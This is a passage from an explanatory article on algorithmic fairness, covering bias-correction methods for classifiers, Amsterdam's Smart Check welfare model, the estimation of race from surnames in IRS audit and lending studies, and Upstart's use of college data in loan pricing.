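In March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority also found the profile discriminatory and unlawful, because DUO had no objective justification for the criteria. That November the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand from the risk-based checks. According to LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*, it set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students, or roughly €6,000 each. All of them get refunds, whatever their background and whatever the inspectors found, because the ministry considers the evidence in every case unlawful. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a state commission on discrimination cited DUO when it advised the government to stop data-driven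 profiling altogether.

### When removing an input would have helped

None of these systems is known to have used race, sex or migration background as an input, and each was built on the assumption that past records were a sound basis for judging new people. They differ in how much deleting parts of the data could have reduced the unequal treatment.

| System | Proxy | Main route | Likely effect of removing the proxy from the inputs |
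|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's tool | The word "women's" and women's colleges | Past decisions | Uncertain, since other terms could replace them |
| Health score | Medical spending | Target variable | Little, since the model would still predict cost |
| Exam grades | School | Input | An end to the limit on pupils' grades, but also to the check on generous teachers |
| DUO's profile | Type of education and distance from parents | Input | A smaller disparity in scores, but not in the officials' choices |

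DUO is the clearest case for deleting inputs, because two of them caused the skew in the scores and one of those had little to justify it. The choice of input still matters, since deleting age alone would probably have made the disparity worse. The 2019 data also suggest that an even-handed score can achieve little when officials then choose whom to check. That year, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high score (a ratio of 0.9), partly because DUO did not know where many migrants' parents lived and put those students in a separate category. Officials still picked students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

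Changing the target variable did more to reduce bias at the hospital than deleting inputs could have, but this approach requires a better record to use as the new target. The researchers had diagnoses and blood tests. An employer in Amazon's position, with little data beyond its past hiring decisions, would first have to find out who does the job well.

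## Ways of correcting trained classifiers and their limits

Obermeyer and colleagues could train a new hospital model to predict illness because the insurance claims recorded it. An organisation without a better target variable has to correct the model it can build. If the model is a classifier, which sorts people into classes such as "flag" and "no flag", developers can change the training data, add a fairness requirement to the training, or alter the finished model's decisions. All three approaches require knowing the group of each person in the training data, and only altering the decisions also requires knowing the group of every new person.

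### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing counts some past cases more heavily than others, so that group membership and outcome are no longer related in the data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each person in group *s* with outcome *c* the weight

*W*(*s*, *c*) = P(*s*) × P(*c*) / P(*s*, *c*)

Here P(*s*) is the group's share of the data, P(*c*) is the outcome's share, and P(*s*, *c*) is the share of people with both.

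In one example, four of five men and two of five women got a job. Women are half the applicants, and 60% of applicants succeeded, so successful women would make up 30% of the data if sex and success were unrelated. They make up only 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20, or 1.5. The weights are 0.67 for unsuccessful women, 0.75 for successful men and 2 for the one unsuccessful man. After weighting, the success rate is 60% for both sexes. Developers can then train any model that accepts weights, and the model does not need a new applicant's sex to make a prediction.

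A model trained on balanced data can still make unbalanced decisions, however. Suppose the approvals in the two-school example (60% from school X and 30% from school Y) are past decisions, and a new model learns only the approval rate for each school. Reweighing changes the rates it learns to about 55% and 35%. If it approves people at those rates, the gap between groups A and B falls from 18 points to 12. A gap remains because most of group A went to school X, which still has the higher rate.

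Kamiran and Calders also tested deleting the protected attribute. On US census income data, a decision tree predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 16.5 percentage points with sex as an input and by 16.7 without it. Another of their methods, which duplicates some borderline cases and removes others, cut the gap to 3.3 points with sex as an input. Accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

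### Training under a fairness constraint

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, put the fairness requirement into the training itself. They treat training as a game in which one player chooses models and the other sets penalties for unfairness. The two players push the following quantity in opposite directions:

*L* = error rate + Σ *λₖ* × (*vₖ* − *cₖ*)

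For each fairness requirement *k*, *vₖ* is the model's disparity, *cₖ* is the disparity the developers will tolerate, and *λₖ* is the current penalty. The first player wants *L* to be low and the second wants it to be high. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with equal penalties.
2. Convert the penalties into a cost for each possible decision about each person in the training data, and train an ordinary model to minimise the total cost.
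3. Measure the new model's disparities, and raise the penalties for the requirements it breaks.
4. Repeat until neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by switching strategy.

This produces a collection of models, and the organisation picks one at random for each new person. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the collection comes close to the lowest error rate the requirements allow.

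For example, suppose the requirement is demographic parity, groups A and B are the same size, and every mistake costs 1. If the penalty for approving too many people from group A is 0.1, the method adds 0.1 to the cost of approving anyone in group A and subtracts 0.1 from the cost for anyone in group B. A model that knew people's groups would then approve members of group A with more than a 55% chance of doing well, and members of group B with more than a 45% chance. Without the penalty, both cut-offs would be 50%.

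The finished model can run without data on anyone's group, but it can then apply the penalty only through proxies. If school is the only clue to group and 80% of people from X are in group A, approving someone from X adds an average penalty of 0.06. The cut-offs become 53% for X and 47% for Y. This narrows the gap between the groups, but an applicant from group B who went to X faces a stricter cut-off than before.

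The method can enforce demographic parity or equalized odds but not calibration or predictive parity, because those two compare people who received the same score or decision, and each new model changes which people those are.

### Adjusting decisions afterwards

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the model unchanged and adjust how an organisation acts on its output. For each new person, their method needs only the model's score or flag and the person's group. If the output is a flag, the method finds the probability, for each group, of keeping a flag and of adding one to somebody who has none.

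The two groups of 1,200 from the COMPAS discussion can show the calculation. Both had a false negative rate of 40%, but the false positive rate was 20% in group A and 6.7% in group B. Let *k* be the chance of keeping a flag in group B and *a* the chance of adding one. To match group A, the method has to flag 60% of group B's reoffenders and 20% of its other members:

- Reoffenders: 0.6*k* + 0.4*a* = 0.6
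- Everyone else: 0.067*k* + 0.933*a* = 0.2

The solution is *k* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.15. The court keeps 90% of the flags in group B, chosen at random, and flags a random 15% of the people without one.

| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People with a flag | 240 | 360 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 180 |
| False flags | 60 | 180 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 20% |
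| Positive predictive value | 75% | 50% |

The groups now satisfy equalized odds. Group B has 120 more false flags, and nobody in group A gains anything. Total errors rise from 540 to 660, while flagging nobody would produce 900. If both kinds of error count equally, no other rule based on these flags achieves equalized odds with fewer errors.

The lottery is also unequal for individuals. Unflagged people in group B now have a 15% chance of getting a flag at random, while unflagged people in group A have no chance of getting one. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) makes this objection to random rules that differ by group.

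When a classifier produces a full range of scores, developers can calculate the false positive rate and the share of reoffenders caught at every possible threshold. They then look for a pair of rates that every group can reach. If the score is better at every threshold for one group, they have to choose randomly between two thresholds for each person in that group to bring its results down to the other group's level. Equal opportunity requires groups to match on only one of the two rates, so one threshold per group is enough.

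Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in tying every group's results to those of the group the model predicts worst, because the organisation then bears part of the burden of poor predictions and has a reason to improve them. In the example, a better score for group A would allow fewer false flags in both groups. Until the court finds one, however, the correction leaves 120 people in group B worse off.

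### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap between groups by making one worse off without helping the other. They imagine a lung cancer screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can catch more cancers among Black patients by lowering the threshold for them, until false alarms reach the most the developers will accept. They could then close the rest of the gap by missing more cancers among white patients, but this would help no Black patient.

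Software can take that second step without anyone intending it. Requiring equal rates does not specify how high the rates must be, and developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing decisions in borderline cases reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate model usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from the guides to two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. The loss is obvious when developers report each group's rate, but hidden when they report only the gap between the rates.

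The objection depends on what the organisation is distributing. If an employer has ten jobs, choosing fewer people from group A lets it choose more from group B. But missing a cancer or wrongly flagging someone in group A does not benefit anyone in group B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. This avoids pointless harm but can still introduce many new errors. Suppose the court in the example allows a false positive rate of at most 10% in any group. Group B already meets the limit. If the court has only the existing flags, it could cancel half of group A's at random, which would spare 60 people a false flag but miss 180 more reoffenders.

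### How the methods compare

Agarwal and colleagues tested reweighing, threshold adjustment and constrained training on four datasets. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Threshold adjustment removed nearly all of it but sometimes led to more errors than constrained training.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two common mistakes made threshold adjustment look worse than it is. First, researchers had compared methods built on different underlying models. Cruz and Hardt corrected for this by resetting each fairness-trained model's thresholds for accuracy alone, which shows how good its underlying scores are. Second, researchers had required threshold adjustment to equalize groups exactly while allowing other methods small gaps, so Cruz and Hardt compared methods at the same remaining disparity.

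Researchers trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US census, with up to 2.3 million records each. Taking the most accurate model and giving each group its own threshold matched or beat every other method they tested, at every level of disparity. Agarwal and colleagues' method also took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model of the same type.

Cruz and Hardt's comparison is the strongest available for tabular data, but it covers only equalized odds, and the best-performing method uses each person's group when making each decision. An organisation that doesn't know people's groups, or may not use them, still has a reason to choose constrained training. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, describes methods that act during training as typically giving the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt's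 results contradict that for tabular data when the organisation can use group membership.

Estimates of the cost in accuracy vary widely:

- On the COMPAS data, equalized-odds adjustment lowered a simple model's accuracy from 66.5% to 62.0% in *CAFP* (2026), while bringing the gap in error rates close to zero.
- Across 12 tasks in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the mildest correction reduced accuracy by 5.0% and improved demographic parity by 46.4%. The strongest reduced accuracy by 10.7% and improved parity by 88.7%.

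In the public policy projects mentioned in the COMPAS discussion, Rodolfa and colleagues (2021) used separate thresholds to equalise one error rate instead of two, with almost no loss of accuracy. Stricter requirements are likely to reduce accuracy more.

Accuracy here also means agreement with the records. If those records are supervisors' biased ratings, a corrected classifier can score as less accurate even though it selects people who do the job better.

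*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that most studies test one dataset at a time, usually COMPAS, the Adult income data or German Credit. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because of its faulty records. They also note that German Credit has only 1,000 cases and dates from 1973 to 1975, and that applicants' sex cannot be reliably recovered from it.

Developers' choices do not closely follow the evidence either. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that changing the training data was the most common type of correction, used in 37.9% of the GitHub projects studied. Yet Cruz and Hardt tested two methods of this type, neither of them reweighing, and both gave poor trade-offs. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) describes such methods as less studied than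 the alternatives and lacking standard tests.

### Subgroups hidden by averages

A correction for race and a correction for sex can both succeed while the model treats Black women badly. Suppose a model approves people at these rates, and each of the four subgroups has 100 members:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

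The model satisfies demographic parity for group and for sex separately, but women in group B are approved a quarter as often as women in group A.

Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 1,024 subgroups, many too small for a reliable estimate. Kearns and colleagues (2018) extended Agarwal and colleagues' game to this problem. One player trains the model, and the other searches for the subgroup with the worst disparity, giving larger subgroups more weight. This protects subgroups that the search can describe using the recorded characteristics, but it offers little protection to very small ones and none to groups defined by unrecorded characteristics.

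Correcting for bias on one attribute can also worsen bias on another, according to earlier research cited in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025). For example, reweighing by nationality changes how much the model learns from parents and from childless people if one nationality has a larger share of parents than another.

### Changes after the correction

Developers calculate a correction from past data, and it can overshoot if the people or the outcomes change. Suppose the court in the earlier example starts assessing different kinds of cases, and the original score's false positive rate for group B rises from 6.7% to 15%. Without correction, group B's rate would still be lower than group A's, which is 20%. But if the court goes on keeping 90% of group B's flags and adding flags to 15% of its unflagged members, the correction raises group B's rate to 26% and reverses the disparity.

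A correction can also change people's later prospects. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) models loans that raise a borrower's credit score when repaid and lower it after a default. In this model, requiring equal approval rates across groups, either for all applicants or only for those who would repay, can raise or lower a disadvantaged group's average score, depending on how far the bank has to relax its standards.

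For example, if repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default takes away 150, lending raises the average score only if more than two-thirds of borrowers repay. If the bank lends to 100 more people with a 70% chance of repaying, their scores rise by 7.5 points on average. If it has to go further and lend to 100 people with a 60% chance, their scores fall by 15 points on average. The approval rates may look fairer in the second case, although the new borrowers end up with worse credit. The calculation leaves out what people do with the money, which might be worth more to them than the lost points.

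### Legal doubts about separate thresholds

Separate thresholds are the most effective method in Cruz and Hardt's comparison, but also the hardest for an employer to use lawfully. They treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which looks very much like disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids American employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

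Reweighing and constrained training can produce a model that applies one rule to everyone. In *Ricci*, the Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of an exam people had already sat, but it also said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups while designing it. That makes a model with one rule for everyone easier to defend, though its developers still use race deliberately during training.

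European law can also forbid different treatment even when statistics support it. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that barred insurers, starting in December 2012, from charging women less than men, despite men's higher accident rates.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department corrected a model by reweighing and then tested it on real applicants. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so being wrongly flagged can distress applicants even if they eventually get the money. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's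 *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Its developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run tests on the city's confidential data.

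A council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the project. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to stop, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
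|---|---|---|
| Share with a flag | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, the choice of measure determined which group seemed worse off. The city measured the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure divides by everyone in the group, so it showed a smaller gap than the false positive rate, which divides only by people with nothing to investigate.

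The model was tested on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. But the gap grew in the share of flags that were wrong, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned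 that the model might still be unfair to migrant women even if it treated migrants fairly on average.

The city went ahead with a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, gives April to July. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

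Cases that deserved investigation were far more common in the training data than among real applicants, so the threshold was probably too low and produced too many flags. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, as in the court example, and chance may also have contributed because there were so few applications.

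De Koning, the pilot's manager, wanted another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, despite its finding that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

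## Measuring disparities when race is not recorded

Amsterdam could measure how its model treated non-Western applicants because the city knew their nationality, but many organisations have no comparable record of race. As Kallus, Mao and Zhou explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), US rules let lenders record race for mortgages but not for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Health insurers lack this information for most members, partly because it is expensive to collect and partly because people fear discrimination if they reveal their race. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), does not ask for it.

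Keeping race out of the files makes deliberate discrimination harder, but it also prevents anyone from calculating selection rates by race. Auditors therefore estimate race from names and addresses, the same details that can bias a decision.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two sets of census figures. For a person with surname *s* who lives in place *g*, the probability of belonging to race *r* is

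P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*′)

Here P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to race *r*, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of all members of race *r* who live in that place. The sum runs over every race.

Suppose half the people with a particular surname are Black and half are white, and one of them lives in a district with 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population.

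- Black: 0.5 × 0.0003 = 0.00015
- White: 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005

The probability that this person is Black is 0.00015 / 0.00020, or 75%. The district need not be mostly Black. If the country has five times as many white people as Black people, the district would have five white residents for every three Black ones.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. This is not quite true, because relatives often live near one another. If Black people with this surname were twice as likely as other Black people to live in the district, the correct probability would be 86%.

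### Why the estimated disparity can be wrong

In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and address, in a case against Ally Bank over car loans. The bank settled for $98 million. Republicans in Congress called the method junk science, and later tests on mortgage data found that it tended to exaggerate disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that the error depends on how an auditor uses the probabilities.

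One option is to set a probability threshold, label everyone above it as a member of the group, and drop people who fall below it for every group. The other is to weight each person by probability, so that someone with a 75% chance of being Black and a 25% chance of being white counts as three-quarters of a Black applicant and a quarter of a white one.

In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods have 100 loan applicants each. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. The auditor knows only where people live and so, using a 50% threshold, assigns everyone in the richer neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poorer one to group B. The table gives group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points. The first two lending patterns come from Chen and colleagues.

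| Lending pattern | True gap | Threshold | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the richer area gets a loan, nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer area: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poorer area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Richer area: 80% of A, 70% of B. Poorer area: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| Both areas: 80% of A, 40% of B | 40 | 16 | 6 |

The threshold exaggerates the gap in the first three patterns because it labels successful members of group B as group A and unsuccessful members of group A as group B. It understates the gap in the last pattern, where the lender discriminates by group and ignores the neighbourhood, because mislabelling then just mixes the two groups.

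Weighting has only one source of error, which is a difference between groups within the same place:

weighted gap = true gap − average of Cov(group, approval) within places / Var(group)

The estimate is too small if members of group A do better than their neighbours from group B, because the covariance is then positive. It is too large if group B does better, and correct if neighbours from both groups fare equally well. Weighting therefore works worst when a lender treats otherwise similar neighbours differently because of race, which is the plainest kind of discrimination.

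Chen and colleagues tested two methods of measuring disparities on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which did record race. They estimated the probability of each race from location alone. Labelling applicants only when a probability passed a threshold exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting applicants by the probabilities understated the gaps, since most people lived in areas where white applicants did better than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and made the exaggeration worse.

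### When the data give only a range

Kallus and colleagues argue that any single estimate of a disparity is spurious unless the auditor can defend strong assumptions. For example, if a share *p* of people in a place belong to a group and a share *q* get a loan, the share who belong to the group and get a loan can be anything from max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) to min(*p*, *q*).

In the second lending pattern, 73 people in the richer area and 27 in the poorer one get loans. Without knowing anyone's group, the auditor can say only that group A received between 43 and 70 of the loans in the richer area and between 0 and 27 in the poorer one. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 14 points in favour of group B to 94 points in favour of group A. More applicants would not narrow that range. It shrinks to a single value only if the proxies perfectly predict either group or outcome, as in the first pattern,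 where neighbourhood determines who gets a loan.

Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. Every range contained the true disparity but also included zero. Surnames and smaller areas would be more informative than counties, but they would not eliminate the problem.

### Race and tax audits in the United States

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated the disparity as a range narrow enough to be useful, rather than as a single figure. They studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits of them. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people.

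They then estimated the disparity in two ways. One was weighting. The other was to fit a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black and read off the difference between 0% and 100%. The true disparity lies between the two results if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often.
- Among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often.

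If the conditions don't hold, the true disparity can fall outside the range of the two estimates. In the third lending pattern, weighting gives 22 points and the line gives 135, and the true figure of 30 lies between them. In the second, the two methods give 18 and 115, and the true figure of 10 lies outside the range. To check the conditions, Treasury economists matched tax records to voter registrations in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole.

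The estimated disparity was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The weighted audit rates were 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, and the rates from the fitted line were 1.71% and 0.36%, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as everyone else. Among the matched North Carolina taxpayers, the disparity using self-reported race was 0.84 points, or 1.28 after reweighting the sample to resemble the country. Estimates for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar. The evidence is strong given that race was not recorded, but it relies on North Carolina being a fair guide to the rest of the country. Without the two conditions, the data could not have shown which group the IRS audited more.

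In the main breakdown, about 70% of the disparity came from differences in audit rates among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for families with children. Alternative breakdowns put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%. The IRS audited about 3.0% of Black claimants, compared with 1.0% of other claimants. About a fifth of the disparity arose because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants more than other people. Around two-thirds of claimants' audits happen before the IRS pays the refund, so a poor family can wait for money it is owed.

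### What the selection algorithm predicts

The IRS picks most of these returns for audit automatically and does not use race. It audited Black claimants more often than other claimants at every level of unreported tax, so the disparity did not arise simply because Black claimants owed more.

Elzayn and colleagues traced much of the disparity to the target variable. According to public documents, the main selection program looks for people who claim credits they are not entitled to. It could instead look for the largest total of unpaid tax, whatever the cause. The researchers had nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which showed what audits find when no algorithm has chosen the cases. They used the credit claimants in this sample to simulate different targets, keeping the share of claimants audited at 1.45%.

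| How the simulation selects claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, for comparison | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. Overclaimed credits usually involve a child who does not qualify, for example because the child lived elsewhere for most of the year. Auditors found such errors on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that Black claimants' lower marriage rates contribute, since the rules can stop someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child. The largest sums, by contrast, come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. These people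 are disproportionately not Black.

An accurate model of the wrong quantity can produce a disparity, as with the hospital score that predicted cost. But prediction errors also contributed here. The disparity was 1.75 points when the simulation used predicted overclaimed credits and 1.08 when it used the true amounts. One possible reason is that birth records more often lack the father's details for children whom Black taxpayers claim, which makes valid claims harder to confirm.

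Targeting unpaid tax would find about $10,200 per selected return instead of $6,000. However, returns from claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of those selected, and auditing one costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The extra tax would more than cover the cost, but these audits take more work, so with its existing staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

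### The tax agency's response

In May 2023 the IRS told the Senate Finance Committee that its initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at disproportionate rates. By September it had validated the study's general findings internally, and it announced substantially fewer audits focused on certain credits, including this one. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was piloting two other ways of selecting cases.

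It is unclear whether this worked. In September 2024 a subcommittee advising the U.S. Treasury called the changes promising but had been unable to assess them thoroughly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found no evidence of a comprehensive review of the selection program's rules. FedScoop reported that some of the program's risk scores varied by sex and dated from 2001. The Treasury's tax inspector general confirmed in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that audits of credit claimants had fallen, and reported that the IRS was testing two new selection models but had no results yet. Fewer audits of claimants should shrink the overall disparity even if selection among claimants stays as uneven as before.

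### Asking people, or matching records safely

The simplest alternative to guessing applicants' race is to ask them. Chen and colleagues note that US lenders may invite applicants to state their race if the answer cannot affect the decision and is used only to check compliance. However, people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a lender surveys 100 Black applicants after approving 50 of them. If 80% of the approved applicants and 40% of the rejected ones reply, the approval rate among respondents is 67%, although the true rate is 50%. Asking before the decision avoids that error. Even a partial survey can help, because an auditor can use the answers to correct estimated probabilities, as Elzayn and colleagues did with the voter records.

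A trusted third party can hold the race data and release only totals. The Dutch statistics office did this for the study of student grants. In the tax study, Treasury economists matched the records in a separate, secured environment and gave the outside researchers only anonymised results. Matching also leaves gaps, since only 47% of the North Carolina records had a unique match.

Encryption could remove the need for anyone to see individual answers about race. In a simple version, each applicant records 1 for "Black" and 0 for any other answer, then splits that number into two random-looking parts that add up to it. An applicant with a 1 might send 812 to the lender and −811 to a regulator. The lender and the regulator each total the parts they received from approved applicants, and adding the two totals gives the number of Black applicants approved. Neither learns any one person's race,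 unless the group is so small that the result reveals it. In 2018, Chen and colleagues cited early research on such methods but wrote that secure protocols for measuring disparities were still lacking.

### The privacy objection and the EU AI Act

People have good reason to object to a file that lists their race. It can leak, and an organisation that collected it to detect discrimination could later use it to discriminate. They also have reason to object to estimates, which assign them a race without asking and are often wrong. In North Carolina, 35% of the taxpayers whom a 50% probability threshold would label Black did not describe themselves that way. Weighting by probability at least avoids labelling individuals. The IRS says it has used the probabilities only to study past audits and will never use them to select anyone.

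European data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, who needed the data to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to developers and users of all AI systems and models, according to a Council of the EU document. The EU's data protection bodies replied in January 2026 that the data should still be used only when strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

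The amended law, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports, and took effect three days later. The exception is now in a new Article 4a. According to the law firm DLA Piper, providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively. According to a European Parliament summary written before the bill was adopted, organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other systems, could also process such data in exceptional cases, to address biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. Even under the exception, an employer that has never recorded applicants' ethnicity would still have to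 ask them or find a way to match or estimate it.

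## Schooling as an input to lending decisions

Upstart is an American lending platform whose machine learning model helps decide who gets a personal loan and at what price. Besides an applicant's credit record, the model uses education, including how much graduates of the applicant's college earn. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, accused Upstart in its report *Educational Redlining* of charging people more for having attended colleges that serve Black and Hispanic students. The dispute led to an unusually detailed public examination of a working credit model.

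### Test applicants from different colleges

The group requested quotes through Upstart's website for a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt. It kept the applicant's job, income and savings the same and changed only the college. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) reports that, over the life of the loan, a graduate of New Mexico State University, which serves many Hispanic students, would pay $1,724 more than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay $3,499 more than the New York University graduate.

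Upstart objected that the group had made 26 requests over two and a half months, all using one person's credit report. It said both the credit report and the model had changed during that time, which explained about half of the price differences. It added that the Howard applicant had received a better rate than about half of the 26, and that no two real applicants would match on everything except college because the model had more than 1,500 variables. The group replied that any relevant change in the credit score fell outside the period its own report covered.

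The last objection is weak, because every correspondence audit compares applicants who would rarely exist in real life. The objection about timing is more serious, but even half of the difference for Howard would be about $1,750. Three colleges are also too few to show how minority-serving colleges fare in general.

Upstart told a group of US senators that it sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by the average admission test scores of incoming students. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. The input was clearly skewed, but these figures don't show how much a college's tier changed anyone's loan.

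Upstart then stopped using test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' income. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. Suppose graduates earn $40,000 on average at those colleges and $50,000 elsewhere. A college in the first group whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college elsewhere whose graduates earn $55,000. The adjustment applied to over 400 colleges but would exclude one where the share was 79%.

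### Tests for close proxies

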